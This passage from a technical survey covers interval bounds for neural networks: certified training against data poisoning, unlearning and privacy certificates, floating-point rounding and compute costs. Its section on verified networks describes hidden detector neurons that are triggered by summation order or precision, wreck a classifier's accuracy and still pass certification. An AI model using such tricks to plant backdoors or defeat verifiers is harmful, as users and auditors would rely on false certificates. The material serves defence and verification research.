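Even if every weight is known, some layers multiply two uncertain factors because both depend on the input. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for each word. It multiplies queries by keys to get scores, turns the scores into probabilities with softmax, and multiplies the probabilities by the values to get weighted averages. If the input is uncertain, both factors in each of these two products are uncertain too.

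Here is a small case with one query q in [0.9, 1.1] and two keys, k1 in [1.9, 2.1] and k2 in [0.9, 1.1]. The scores are

- q·k1 in [1.71, 2.31], and
- q·k2 in [0.81, 1.21].

The softmax rule from line 3 gives the first word a probability in [0.62, 0.82] and the second a probability in [0.18, 0.38]. The true range for the first word is only [0.67, 0.79], because both scores depend on the same q and interval arithmetic treats them as independent. If both words have value 1, the layer returns exactly 1, since the probabilities add up to 1, but interval arithmetic adds the two ranges and returns roughly [0.80, 1.20]. A transformer verifier that uses plain intervals therefore loosens its bounds twice per attention layer, once in the scores and once in the average.

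Gated units have the same problem on a smaller scale. They multiply a signal, entry by entry, by a gate computed from the same input, typically with values between 0 and 1. The element-wise rule bounds this product but treats the gate and the signal as independent.

### Abstract Gradient Training

Abstract Gradient Training, the method of Sosnin and colleagues, repeats lines 1 to 9 for every batch of a training run. It fixes the data order, the initial weights and settings such as the learning rate, so the guarantee does not cover a run that shuffles the data differently.

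If people can only remove or replace examples, the inputs of the remaining examples are exact, and the only uncertainty in lines 1 to 7 comes from the weights. If people can also shift the features or labels slightly, the inputs and labels become intervals too. Sosnin and colleagues use the plain interval rules for the backward pass even when they bound the forward pass with CROWN, a tighter method that tracks linear relations between layers.

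The main difficulty is line 8, which has to take account of the limit of n changed examples. Each type of change has its own rule. In a batch of b examples, with every weight handled separately, the upper bound on the average gradient is as follows:

- **Removal of up to n examples.** Drop the n smallest upper bounds and average the remaining b − n.
- **Replacement of up to n examples.** Drop the n smallest upper bounds, add nκ to the sum of the rest and divide by b. An arbitrary new example could have an arbitrarily large gradient, so training must first clip every gradient entry to [−κ, κ].
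- **Bounded changes to up to n examples.** Compute each example's upper bound with and without the change. Add the n largest differences to the sum of the unchanged bounds and divide by b.

The lower bounds mirror these rules. Only ranking by value is sound, and the paper's proofs use it, although the paper describes the ranking as "by magnitude". For example, with two gradients, −10 and 1, removing the first raises the average to 1, but keeping the entry with the larger magnitude would give an upper bound of −10.

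The following table applies the rules to one weight and a batch of four examples, whose gradients lie in [0.1, 0.3], [−0.2, 0.1], [0.4, 0.5] and [−0.6, −0.4]. We assume that κ = 1 and that a bounded change can move either end of an example's interval outwards by 0.2.

| Permitted change | Bounds on the average gradient |
|---|---|
| None in this batch | [−0.075, 0.125] |
| Bounded change to one example | [−0.125, 0.175] |
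| Bounded change to all four | [−0.275, 0.325] |
| Removal of one example | [−0.233, 0.3] |
| Replacement of one example | [−0.425, 0.475] |

Replacing one example in a batch of size b moves each bound by at most 2κ/b. With κ = 1, this limit is 0.5 for a batch of four and 0.0002 for a batch of 10,000.

Two simplifications make these bounds wider than necessary. The rules use the n worst examples for each weight separately, while a real attacker has to choose the same n examples for every weight. The rules also allow n changes in every batch, but the guarantee covers only n changes in the whole dataset, because all of them might fall into the same batch.

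### Certificates against poisoned data

To certify a prediction, one passes the test input through the network with the final weight intervals. If the lower bound of the predicted class's score is at least as high as the upper bound of every other class's score, the prediction is "certified stable", meaning no permitted change to the training data would alter it. If it is also correct, it is "certified correct". The certified accuracy is the share of certified correct predictions on a test set. For a backdoor attack, where the attacker also adds a trigger to the test input, the input is represented as a box too.

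Sosnin and colleagues first tested regression on about two million records of household electricity use. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units for one pass over the data, in batches of 10,000. The bounds on the error were still informative when an attacker could slightly change every example in a batch. Larger batches tightened the bounds, while wider or deeper networks and higher learning rates loosened them.

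On MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, the attacker could flip labels. Because interval bounds are weak with ten classes, the researchers first reduced each image to 32 numbers and trained a linear model on them. When the attacker could flip only a few labels, the model's certified accuracy could exceed that of randomized smoothing, a statistical method. Deep partition aggregation, which splits the data among many models and lets them vote, gave stronger guarantees in every scenario, but it used 3,000 models instead of one.

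In a test on retinal scans, the researchers trained a network to separate normal from abnormal scans, but held back those with one abnormality, drusen. They then retrained the last dense layer with batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed drusen and might be poisoned. The certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until an attacker could change about 600 labels per batch, or 20% of the drusen scans. When the attacker could alter pixels instead, changes of more than 0.02 to about 500 scans were enough to cancel the gain. The backdoor guarantee was weaker, since a trigger of size 0.009 in the test image pushed the certified accuracy below 50% even without poisoning.

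The largest network in these tests predicts a car's steering angle from camera images. Retraining only its dense layers on a video with difficult lighting lowered the ordinary error on that video. But the certified error grew with the number of labels that could be wrong, and it was highly sensitive to how far each label could move.

None of the experiments ran for more than ten passes through the data, and those with convolutional networks computed bounds only for retraining dense layers. Sosnin and colleagues write that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes.

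### Certificates for unlearning and privacy

Unlearning means removing the influence of certain people's data from a model, for example after they ask a company to delete it. A prediction certified stable under the removal of n examples would not change if the model were retrained without up to n of them. In a test with 3,000 artificial points in two classes, removal gave the tightest bounds of all the permitted changes, because it never introduces unknown data.

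One possible use is to keep a service running while deletion requests are pending. A common approach divides the data among several models and takes each model offline for retraining when that model receives a request. *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* points out that an attacker could shut down all d models with roughly d·log(d) simultaneous requests. If each model can still give certified answers with up to k requests pending, the attacker needs about kd·log(kd) requests.

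Under differential privacy, one person's data can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. A service can achieve this by adding random noise to each prediction. The noise usually has to cover the worst case over all possible datasets, in which one person's data flips a yes-or-no answer from 0 to 1. With certificates, the service can add less noise to answers that are far from flipping. If a prediction is stable under n replacements, its smooth sensitivity is at most e^(−βn), where β can be as large as ε/6, and the noise can shrink in proportion to this sensitivity. With ε = 1, β = 1/6 and n = 50, the bound is about 0.00024, compared with 1 in the worst case.

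The same paper tested this on the retinal scans and on film reviews. For the scans, well over 90% of the test predictions were certified for small numbers of added or removed examples, and accuracy stayed high at values of ε up to ten times smaller than the standard method could handle. For the reviews, the researchers used the language model GPT-2 to turn each of 40,000 texts into 768 numbers, then trained a network with 100 hidden units to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The network reached nearly 80% accuracy, and some predictions were certified for as many as 50 changes. The guarantees weakened as training went on, so stopping early gave more privacy. On the scans, clipping the gradients harder also raised the share of certified predictions, but it lowered the accuracy.

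### Boxes of safe weights

Abstract Gradient Training starts with a set of possible datasets and computes a box of weights. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead start with a requirement on an old task and search for the largest box of weights that provably meets it. They need only lines 1 and 2, and use Rump's product for the layers. For each example, they combine the lower bound on the correct class's score with the upper bounds on the other classes' scores. If the correct class still has the highest score, every model in the box classifies that example correctly.

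The search alternates between enlarging the box and raising the penalty for missing the requirement. Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the search uses the probability of the correct class instead. A final check then certifies the actual accuracy. Any training method can then update the model, as long as each weight that leaves its interval is moved back to the nearest endpoint. With several old tasks, the weights have to stay in the intersection of all the boxes.

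A guarantee for future data must also allow for the test sample being finite. For an accuracy measured on N held-out examples, the required margin is √(log(1/β)/(2N)), where β is the accepted probability that the guarantee is wrong. With 10,000 examples and β = 0.01, the margin is 1.5 percentage points.

In tests that split MNIST into five tasks of two digits each, the method was competitive with standard ways to prevent forgetting, which offer no guarantee. The search tended to widen intervals for weights that hardly affect the output, so the largest box was not always the most useful. With an ordinary box, accuracy on the second task was 20%. Steering the search by using a little data from that task to choose which 82.5% of the weights to hold fixed raised accuracy to 73% on average, although results varied widely between runs.

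Depth is a more serious obstacle because uncertainty in an early layer passes through all the later ones. In a deep network, the search therefore leaves the early layers almost no room to change. For the larger models, the researchers bounded only the final part. In one experiment, they trained a linear layer to detect hate speech from the fixed outputs of five language models, then updated it on five other datasets. The updates kept a certified minimum accuracy on the original data, sometimes by giving up a little accuracy on the new data.

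### Explanations and controllers

Many explanations of a network's decision use the input gradient, the derivatives of the loss or of an output score with respect to each input. A tiny change to an image can alter this gradient completely while the decision stays the same. In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) bound this gradient with the forward and backward passes described above. The resulting box contains every explanation an attacker could produce by changing the input or the weights within given limits.

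The box yields two kinds of certificate. The distance from the original gradient to the farthest corner of the box is an upper bound on how much any attack can distort the explanation. To show that no attack can produce a particular false explanation, one measures the distance from that explanation to the nearest point of the box.

Wicker and colleagues modelled uncertain weights by letting each weight w vary by ±γ|w|. Every non-zero weight then has relative precision γ, which suits Rump's product better than a fixed tolerance does. The researchers also trained networks to keep the box small. Of the methods they tested, only theirs produced certified explanations on all six datasets, which ranged from financial tables to medical images.

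*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* uses the same bounds to stop a network from relying on irrelevant clues, such as a hospital's label on an X-ray. People mark the irrelevant part of each image, and training penalizes the largest change in the gradient that altering that part could cause. On a version of MNIST with misleading patches, average accuracy was 97.0%, compared with 93.1% for the best earlier method based on interval bounds and 63.9% for ordinary training.

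The experiment also shows how much the tightness of gradient bounds depends on training. The certified interval for the gradient at an irrelevant pixel was about 500 wide on average after ordinary training, and 0.93 wide after training with the interval penalty. On a set of skin images with similar patches, the width fell from 6,700 to 1.3. The paper has results for the interval version on four image datasets, but none for its text dataset or for its largest set of photographs, where it used only sampling and simulated attacks.

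For a controller, we need the derivatives of several outputs at once. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. A backward pass computes the Jacobian if it starts with the identity matrix instead of a loss gradient. In the running example, the two derivatives form a Jacobian with one row. The weights of a finished controller are known, so all the uncertainty in its Jacobian comes from the slopes of its activation functions.

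Harapanahalli and colleagues need such bounds because their proof about nearby trajectories depends on the derivatives of the whole system. By the chain rule, these derivatives are A + B·J, where J is the controller's Jacobian and A and B are the derivatives of the system's dynamics with respect to the state and the control signal. If B also varies over the region, B·J is another product of two uncertain matrices.

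## Keeping the bounds valid in floating-point arithmetic

The formulas so far enclose every possible result if the arithmetic is exact. But computers round almost every sum and product, so a program using them can return an interval that leaves out a reachable value. The error is usually tiny, but it can still invalidate a proof.

Directed rounding keeps the bounds valid by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Another method is to add an explicit error term, which widens the interval by the most that rounding could have changed the result. The choice between them depends mainly on the hardware. Most verification tools bound only the network as defined in exact arithmetic, not the program that people actually run, which has rounding errors of its own.

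### How rounding breaks a sound formula

A floating-point number has p significant binary digits, where p is 53 in 64-bit arithmetic and 24 in 32-bit arithmetic. By default, a computer rounds each result to the nearest floating-point number. The relative error from this rounding is at most the unit roundoff, u = 2^−p.

In the running example with uncertain weights, the largest value of z1 is 1.1 + 2.1 = 3.2. Neither 1.1 nor 2.1 is a 32-bit floating-point number. The nearest ones are about 1.10000002 and 2.09999990, and their sum rounds to 3.1999998. The computed upper bound is about 0.0000002 too low, although the formula gives the exact hull. The stored interval for the second weight no longer contains −2.1, and the addition then rounds the upper bound down, which is a separate error.

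A looser formula does not reliably protect against rounding errors. Rump's product loosens only the lower bound for z1, so a rounding error can still make the upper bound too small.

### Two things to enclose

A program that bounds a network's output can aim to enclose the result in exact real arithmetic, or the output of the deployed program, which rounds in its own precision and adds numbers in its own order. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call the first property theoretical soundness and the second practical soundness.

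Floating-point addition is not associative, so the order of the additions can change the result. Above 2^24, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 2 apart, and 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24. Thus (2^24 + 1) + 1 gives 2^24, while 2^24 + (1 + 1) gives 2^24 + 2. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so a deployed network can produce different outputs for the same input.

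Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would fully achieve the first aim but not the second. The remedies below were designed for the first aim, although the error term can also be used for the second.

### Directed rounding

The IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic includes modes that always round down or always round up. An interval program rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, including when it first stores the data. In the example, −2.1 becomes about −2.1000001, and the upper bound for z1 becomes 3.2000003.

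For matrices, it is enough to set the mode once and run a whole matrix product. If every multiplication and every addition rounds down, each entry of the result is at most the exact value, whatever the order of the additions. Rump combines this with the three-product formula as follows:

1. Convert both interval matrices to midpoint-radius form, mA ± rA and mB ± rB.
2. Rounding up, compute the radius rC = |mA|·rB + rA·(|mB| + rB).
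3. Still rounding up, compute the upper bound mA·mB + rC.
4. Rounding down, compute the lower bound mA·mB − rC.

The last two steps both include the midpoint product, so there are four matrix products in total. A program can also use one rounding mode throughout, because rounding (−A)·B up and negating the result is equivalent to rounding A·B down.

In the first step, using half the width as the radius can fail for narrow intervals. For example, the ends of [1, 1 + 2u] are neighbouring floating-point numbers, so the midpoint 1 + u must be rounded to one of them. With a radius of u, rounding the midpoint to 1 gives [1 − u, 1 + u], which leaves out the upper end, and rounding it to 1 + 2u leaves out the lower end.

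A safe conversion of [a, b] computes the midpoint first and then measures the radius from it, rounding up both times:

m = (a + b)/2 and r = m − a.

Since m is at or above the true midpoint, it is at least as far from a as from b, so r covers both ends. In the example, m = 1 + 2u and r = 2u, which gives the interval [1, 1 + 4u]. Rump proved that, if no underflow occurs, the conversion adds at most 2u·(|μ| + ρ) to the radius, where μ and ρ are the exact midpoint and radius. To convert back, the program rounds m − r down and m + r up.

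### Software that ignores the rounding mode

Directed rounding works only if every layer of software respects the rounding mode. Revol and Théveny (2013), in *Numerical Reproducibility and Parallel Computations*, collected cases where this failed. In one, taken from a gcc bug report, a program divided a by b rounding down, switched the mode, and divided again rounding up. An optimizing compiler may reuse the first result to save a division, which produces an interval of zero width.

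Matrix libraries are another risk. Revol and Théveny knew of no BLAS library whose documentation guaranteed that it would respect the caller's rounding mode, and they found that some multithreading environments ignored it. In MATLAB, one researcher could set the mode from an external routine, but later events, such as calling a nonexistent function, could reset it.

Even a library that follows the rounding mode can give wrong bounds if it uses a fast algorithm such as Strassen's, which uses fewer multiplications but adds and subtracts blocks of the matrices. An upper bound on x − z requires a lower bound on z, so rounding every operation up no longer guarantees an upper bound. The argument for directed rounding holds only for libraries that compute each entry of the product directly as a sum of products.

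### Rounding to nearest with an error term

On a GPU, the usual hardware for neural networks, directed rounding is often unavailable. As Ozaki and colleagues explain, a program cannot switch the rounding mode of a matrix routine that is already compiled, such as those in NVIDIA's cuBLAS library. It must therefore accept a midpoint rounded to nearest and add a bound on the error to the radius. If fl(AB) is the computed product and n is the inner dimension, meaning the number of terms in each sum, then

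|AB − fl(AB)| ≤ n·u·|A|·|B|,

barring overflow and underflow. This is an a priori error bound, because it follows from the sizes of the factors before anyone computes the product. It also holds for every order of summation, which removes the objection from Revol and Théveny to the three-product version of Rump's method.

The radius formula of that version still applies, with n·u in place of (n + 2)·u. But the GPU also rounds to nearest when it evaluates this formula, so the computed radius could be slightly too small. Ozaki and colleagues correct for this with two inflation factors. After a single addition or multiplication of non-negative numbers, the program multiplies the result by

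θ = 1 + 2u,

which moves it at least to the next larger floating-point number and therefore above the exact value. After a matrix product of non-negative matrices, it multiplies by

κ = 1/(1 − (n + 1)·u),

which covers the errors of all n terms at once, and then by θ, because multiplying by κ is itself a rounded operation. The factor κ requires (n + 1)·u to be less than 1.

In full, the calculation has five steps:

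1. Compute the midpoint mA·mB, rounding to nearest.
2. Compute |mB| + rB and multiply by θ.
3. Compute n·u·|mB| and multiply by θ, then add rB and multiply by θ again.
4. Multiply |mA| by the matrix from step 3 and rA by the matrix from step 2, and multiply both products by κ and then θ.
5. Add the two products and multiply by θ to get the radius.

Conversions between the two forms need similar treatment. To convert endpoints a and b to a midpoint m and radius r, the program can compute m as (a + b)/2 rounded to nearest, and r as the larger of m − a and b − m, multiplied by θ. To convert back, it computes m − r and m + r and moves each outwards by 2u times its absolute value.

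### How large the error term is

For an inner dimension of 1,024, n·u depends strongly on the number format. The 16-bit format in the table is the IEEE one, not bfloat16, which has a wider range and fewer digits.

| Format of the sums | u | n·u | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 2^−53 | 1.1 × 10^−13 | 1 + 1.1 × 10^−13 |
| 32-bit | 2^−24 | 6.1 × 10^−5 | 1.00006 |
| 16-bit | 2^−11 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| bfloat16 | 2^−8 | 4 | not defined |

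These figures are relative to |A|·|B|, which can be much larger than AB because positive and negative terms cancel in AB. If the entries of A and B come from a standard normal distribution, an entry of |A|·|B| is about 650, while a typical entry of AB has magnitude about 32. The error term is then 0.04 in 32-bit arithmetic, or about 0.1% of a typical result. In 16-bit arithmetic it is about 330, ten times as large as a typical result.

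If the weights are accurate to 1% and the input is exact, the intervals have a radius of 0.01·|A|·|B| even without the error term. The 32-bit term increases this radius by 0.6%, and the 16-bit term makes it 51 times as large. An interval program should therefore accumulate its sums in at least 32 bits, even if it stores the matrices in 16.

Rump notes that a priori bounds are usually much larger than the true error, because individual rounding errors tend to cancel. But the bounds cannot be made much smaller in general, since in the worst case the errors all have the same sign.

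### Tensor cores

Most matrix products in neural networks now run on special units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores and AMD calls matrix cores. The bound n·u·|A|·|B| assumes that every operation follows the IEEE standard, but these units mostly don't follow it. NVIDIA's documentation doesn't specify the order of accumulation or the rounding, so researchers have had to infer them by running test inputs.

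Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, built software models of the tensor cores in eleven GPUs, from the Volta generation of 2017 to Blackwell, and compared them with the hardware on random inputs. With 16-bit inputs, a tensor core multiplies exactly and adds a block of 4, 8 or 16 products to the running total at once. It shifts all the terms to match the largest one and cuts off the digits that no longer fit. It then truncates the sum if the output is 32-bit, or rounds it to nearest if the output is 16-bit. The 64-bit units follow the standard and support all four of its rounding modes, so for 64-bit products the compiled library, not the hardware, prevents directed rounding.

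Truncation in tensor cores differs from rounding towards zero, but only when the terms have opposite signs. In that case, a tensor-core result is not a safe bound in either direction. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (Valpey, Li and colleagues, 2025) used an automated theorem prover to find inputs that reveal the difference, which earlier tests had missed because it depends on the signs. On Volta and its successor Turing, adding −2^−40 to 2 returns 2, which is larger than the exact sum. Rounding towards zero would return the next number below 2. *Hawkeye* (2026), an attempt to reproduce GPU results exactly, describes truncation on the later Hopper generation as rounding towards zero, and found 25 digits in Hopper's accumulator, compared with 24 in the earlier Ampere generation.

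All terms in the radius are nonnegative, so truncation always makes the result too small, which can make the bounds invalid. Suppose a sum on a Volta GPU starts with 1 and adds 1,023 products, each just below 2^−23. The GPU discards every product and returns 1, while the exact sum is about 1.00012. The factor κ for 32-bit arithmetic raises the result only to 1.00006, so the radius is still too small.

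The published models can be used to correct the constant. If the blocks form a single chain, counting the digits that each block can lose gives a worst-case error of c·n·u·|A|·|B|, where u = 2^−24 and c is about 2.5 on Volta, 1.25 on Ampere and 0.6 on Hopper and Blackwell. Setting c = 3 would cover all four architectures for 16-bit inputs, barring underflow. It would not cover 8-bit inputs on Hopper's native 8-bit units, which keep only 13 binary digits after the point during addition. The worst-case error there is about 0.13·|A|·|B| for n = 1,024, even though the output has 32 bits.

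These constants depend on the hardware. In *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026) found that AMD's first data-centre generation, CDNA 1, adds each block of 16-bit products exactly and rounds once to nearest, which is more accurate than the standard bound requires. Its successor, CDNA 2, does not support subnormal numbers (the smallest ones) in 16-bit inputs, so the underflow condition matters more.

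Libraries can also replace 64-bit products with combinations of low-precision ones, because low-precision units are much faster. Abdelfattah, Dongarra and colleagues (2025) showed in *Analysis of Floating-Point Matrix Multiplication Computed via Integer Arithmetic* that one such scheme can become inaccurate when the entries within a row of A or a column of B differ greatly in size. In *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores*, Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) address this by examining the data first, choosing the number of digits to suit it, and falling back to native 64-bit arithmetic when necessary. They aim for the accuracy of an ordinary 64-bit product, not a directed bound, so an interval program that relies on such a library still needs an error term with a constant proved for that scheme.

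### Verified networks that fail when deployed

Rounding had caused verifiers to give wrong results before 2025. According to Szász and colleagues, Zombori and colleagues (2021) built a network that caused numerical errors in the optimization software that some verifiers use. In the same year, Jia and Rinard exploited differences in precision between the verifier and the deployed network. The 2025 study is more general because the failures it describes occur even when the verifier's computation has no numerical errors.

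Szász and colleagues based their proofs on a network that only adds constants. Each constant is an interval of zero width, so rounding is the only source of uncertainty. They first proved that if interval arithmetic with directed rounding uses the same precision and order of addition as the deployed program, its interval contains both the exact sum and the program's output.

The guarantee no longer holds when the deployed program adds the numbers in a different order. Interval arithmetic evaluates (1 + 1) + ω without rounding error and returns the single point ω + 2. A program that computes (ω + 1) + 1 returns ω, which lies outside that bound. Sorting the numbers first doesn't solve the problem. For ω and three copies of 1.25, adding from largest to smallest gives ω + 6, while adding from smallest to largest gives ω + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order that gives the lowest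 or highest result is NP-hard in general.

More advanced verifiers track linear relations between a network's quantities. Constants have no such relations, so for them methods such as CROWN and DeepPoly reduce to interval arithmetic. Zonotope methods, which describe the reachable set as a sum of line segments, add a small allowance for rounding at each step. Even so, when they add nine 1s together and then add ω, their lower bound is above ω, which is the floating-point result of adding the 1s to ω one at a time.

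The researchers hid a "detector" neuron in an MNIST classifier. The simplest detector computes ω + 1 − ω, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Others depend on the order of summation. When the detector activates, it changes the network's answers, and accuracy falls from 98.11% to 0.11%. The computing environment triggers the detector, so an attacker does not need to alter the input.

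The researchers tested three order-based versions in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, CPU or GPU, and batches of one or ten images. The first version misbehaved in five environments and the second in one. With PyTorch on a GPU, increasing the batch size from one to ten raised the first version's accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%. The third, which very few orders trigger, never misbehaved in these tests.

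They then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on the networks, using 100 test images. A verifier passed if it certified none of the images.

| Hidden trigger | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|
| Precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order, first version | 10 of 10 |
| Order, second version | 4 of 10 |
| Order, third version | 0 of 10 |

Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on the second version to luck, such as slightly wider intervals or an unusual order of addition, because they prove that none of these methods guarantees success. The results show that a certificate for the exact network gives little assurance about a deployed network that came from an untrusted source. They do not measure how often an ordinary trained network would violate its certificate, since the tested networks were built to deceive.

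### Covering every order of summation

The study does not offer a verifier that is sound in practice. It suggests that building one would require strong assumptions about the deployment, such as a fixed and known order of operations that the verifier could follow exactly. It also mentions the alternative of using fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors are easier to bound.

For networks made of matrix products and ReLU, the a priori bound offers a simpler option, because it covers all orders at once. Let a layer have known weights W as the deployed program stores them, a bias b, and inputs m ± r. Whatever order the program uses, its rounding error is at most (n + 1)·u·(|W|·|x| + |b|), where u belongs to the deployed precision and the bias counts as one more term. It is therefore enough to replace the output radius |W|·r with

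|W|·(r + (n + 1)·u·(|m| + r)) + (n + 1)·u·|b|.

This requires no extra matrix product. ReLU adds no rounding error, so applying the rule at every layer gives an interval that contains every possible output of the deployed network. The verifier must still account for its own rounding errors, using either of the two remedies.

The hardest detector in the study sums 512 ones together with ω and −ω. The exact sum is 512, but some orders of floating-point addition give 0. With 514 terms whose absolute values add up to about 2^25, the error term is about 1,028, so the interval is roughly [−516, 1,540] and contains 0. A verifier using this interval would correctly not certify the network. The interval is this wide because the weights are huge and cancel each other. Ordinary weights give a far smaller error term, as the table of formats shows.

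The method still depends on knowing the precision used in deployment and, on tensor cores, the right constant. The bounds must also allow for the library's error in computing functions such as tanh and softmax.

### Which tools control rounding, and when it matters

Szász and colleagues report that the developers of DeepZ and DeepPoly claim soundness under floating-point arithmetic, but only for the network evaluated in exact arithmetic. RefineZono and RefinePoly refine those bounds with an optimization solver, as MIPVerify does with interval bounds, so a numerical error in the solver can invalidate the guarantee. In the 2025 tests, MIPVerify, RefinePoly and MN-BaB gave wrong results for the network of Zombori and colleagues. The β-CROWN verifier, which can run in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic on a CPU or GPU, gave the correct result for that network in 64-bit arithmetic but missed the precision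 trigger in every configuration.

The standard IBP equations do not account for rounding errors. When a program evaluates them in PyTorch with the default rounding to nearest, the results approximate the bounds very closely but are not proven bounds. Xie and Alanwar state this limitation for their own guarantees. A GPU verifier that uses precompiled matrix routines is sound for the exact network only if it adds an error term.

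Rounding error hardly matters during certified training, because the bounds only guide the training and don't serve as proofs. For a final certificate, one can compare the margin with the accumulated error terms. If the lower bound on the correct class's lead is 0.3 and the error terms add up to 0.001 by the last layer, the certificate still holds for the exact network.

Rounding control is essential in three situations. The first is low-precision arithmetic, where the error term can exceed the radius. The second is very narrow intervals, such as those at the start of Abstract Gradient Training, where the weight intervals have zero width and so no radius to absorb a rounding error. The third is a network from someone who might benefit from a false certificate, because that person can choose weights that make the rounding errors large enough to produce one.

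## What the bounds cost in time and memory

Interval bounds multiply the arithmetic of a neural network by a small constant, so they take little computation compared with most other methods of proof. Sosnin and colleagues write that every interval matrix operation takes at most four times as much computation as its ordinary counterpart, which is correct for Rump's product but not for some of the alternatives. Memory can be a bigger problem than time, because bounding a training step may require a separate gradient for every example in the batch.

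### Testing the factor of four

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), an earlier account of the same training method, makes the same claim and cites only Rump's algorithm. The 2025 paper also cites Nguyen. The table shows what each operation takes.

| Operation | Ordinary version | Interval version |
|---|---|---|
| Addition or subtraction | 1 addition | 2 additions |
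| Scaling by a known number | 1 multiplication | 2 multiplications |
| Element-wise multiplication | 1 multiplication | 2 to 4 multiplications and up to 6 comparisons |
| Multiplication by a known matrix | 1 matrix product | 2 matrix products, or 3 with directed rounding |
| Rump's product | 1 matrix product | 3 matrix products, or 4 with directed rounding |
| Nguyen–Revol product | 1 matrix product | 5 matrix products, or 7 with directed rounding |

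Element-wise multiplication stays within the limit only if comparisons aren't counted as operations. If they are counted, the four-product rule takes ten operations, compared with one for ordinary multiplication. This rarely matters, since a layer performs far fewer element-wise operations than multiplications inside matrix products.

The Nguyen–Revol product exceeds the limit under any way of counting, and Nguyen's earlier method takes nine products. So the claim is true of Rump's algorithm, but the citation to Nguyen doesn't support it.

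### One layer

For a layer with 1,024 × 1,024 weights and a batch of 256 examples, one matrix product takes 2 × 1,024 × 1,024 × 256 operations, or about 0.54 billion.

| Calculation | Matrix products | Operations (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary layer | 1 | 0.54 |
| Fixed weights, interval inputs | 2 | 1.07 |
| Interval weights, Rump's product | 3 | 1.61 |
| The same with directed rounding | 4 | 2.15 |
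| Interval weights, Nguyen–Revol product | 5 | 2.68 |
| The same with directed rounding | 7 | 3.76 |

Everything else in Rump's product, including the absolute values and the conversions between the two forms, adds about 6 million operations, or 0.4%. The share is much larger for a single input, because the three products take only 6.3 million operations, while converting the weights to midpoint-radius form and taking their absolute values adds 4.2 million. A program that certifies inputs one at a time should prepare the weights once and store the result.

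### One training step

An ordinary training step performs three matrix products at a hidden layer, for the output, the gradient passed back and the weight gradient. The third product computes each example's weight gradient and sums over the examples in one operation. The interval version can't combine these steps if it has to find the n most extreme examples for each weight, as Abstract Gradient Training requires.

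If up to n examples can be removed, each gradient entry takes two multiplications and two additions with interval weights, Rump's product and inputs from a ReLU. Finding the n extreme examples also takes at least one comparison for each bound.

| Part of the step | Ordinary | Interval | Interval, directed rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer output | 0.54 | 1.61 | 2.15 |
| Gradient for the layer before | 0.54 | 1.61 | 2.15 |
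| Weight gradients and their sum | 0.54 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Finding the extreme examples | none | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Total (billions of operations) | 1.61 | 4.83 | 5.91 |

The interval step takes 3.0 times as many operations as the ordinary one, or 3.7 times with directed rounding. These figures agree well with the "roughly four times" that Sosnin and colleagues report for the forward and backward passes together.

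Two choices push the total above four. Using the Nguyen–Revol product for the backward pass and the four-product rule for the forward pass, both with directed rounding, raises it to 4.7. Certifying against bounded changes to the examples raises it to 5.7 times as many operations as ordinary training, or 7.0 times with directed rounding. The rule for this needs each example's gradient bounds with and without the change, so the program has to run both passes twice.

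Some applications also need several complete training runs, because each run gives a guarantee for one value of n. Making a private prediction, for example, requires finding the largest n for which the answer stays the same. For one artificial dataset, Sosnin and colleagues computed separate weight bounds for every n from 1 to 100.

These factors stay constant as the network grows, but tighter methods scale worse than interval propagation. For a network with m layers of n units and n outputs, interval propagation takes time proportional to mn² per example, while CROWN takes time proportional to m²n³. With three layers of 1,024 units, the second expression is about 3,000 times as large as the first, although the true ratio also depends on constant factors. Interval weights multiply CROWN's running time by a further factor of up to four.

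### Memory

Storing two bounds instead of one number doubles the memory. In 32-bit arithmetic, the weights of the example layer grow from 4 MiB to 8 MiB, and the inputs for the batch grow from 1 MiB to 2 MiB. The intermediate results kept for the backward pass also double. Library calls add temporary copies, because matrices such as |mA| must be computed in full before the call starts.

The weight gradients are a different matter. Ordinary training keeps only their sum, which takes 4 MiB. Separate lower and upper bounds for 256 examples take

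256 × 1,024 × 1,024 × 2 × 4 bytes = 2 GiB,

which is 512 times as much. With bounded changes to the examples, a program that stores both versions of every gradient needs 4 GiB.

The memory required grows with the batch size, and large batches make the guarantees useful. A batch of 10,000, the size that Sosnin and colleagues used for household electricity data, would need 78 GiB for the example layer. Their own networks were much smaller, but the hidden layer of their film-review classifier still has 76,800 weights, and their batch setting was large enough to hold all 40,000 reviews. Storing all the separate bounds for that layer at once would take about 23 GiB.

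A program doesn't have to hold all 2 GiB of bounds in memory at once. Each entry of an example's weight gradient is the product of one entry of the gradient G and one entry of the layer's input, so the program can compute all the bounds from two interval matrices of 2 MiB each. The rules for combining examples also treat each weight separately. The program can therefore take 16 rows of the weight matrix, compute their bounds for all 256 examples in 32 MiB, combine them across examples, and move on to the next 16 rows. The number of multiplications stays the same.

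If n is small, another option is to process the examples one by one. The upper bound under removal requires only a running sum and the n smallest values so far for each weight. Computing both bounds this way takes 8(n + 1) MiB, or 88 MiB for n = 10. The memory saving shrinks as n grows and disappears as n approaches the batch size.

### Running times on ordinary processors

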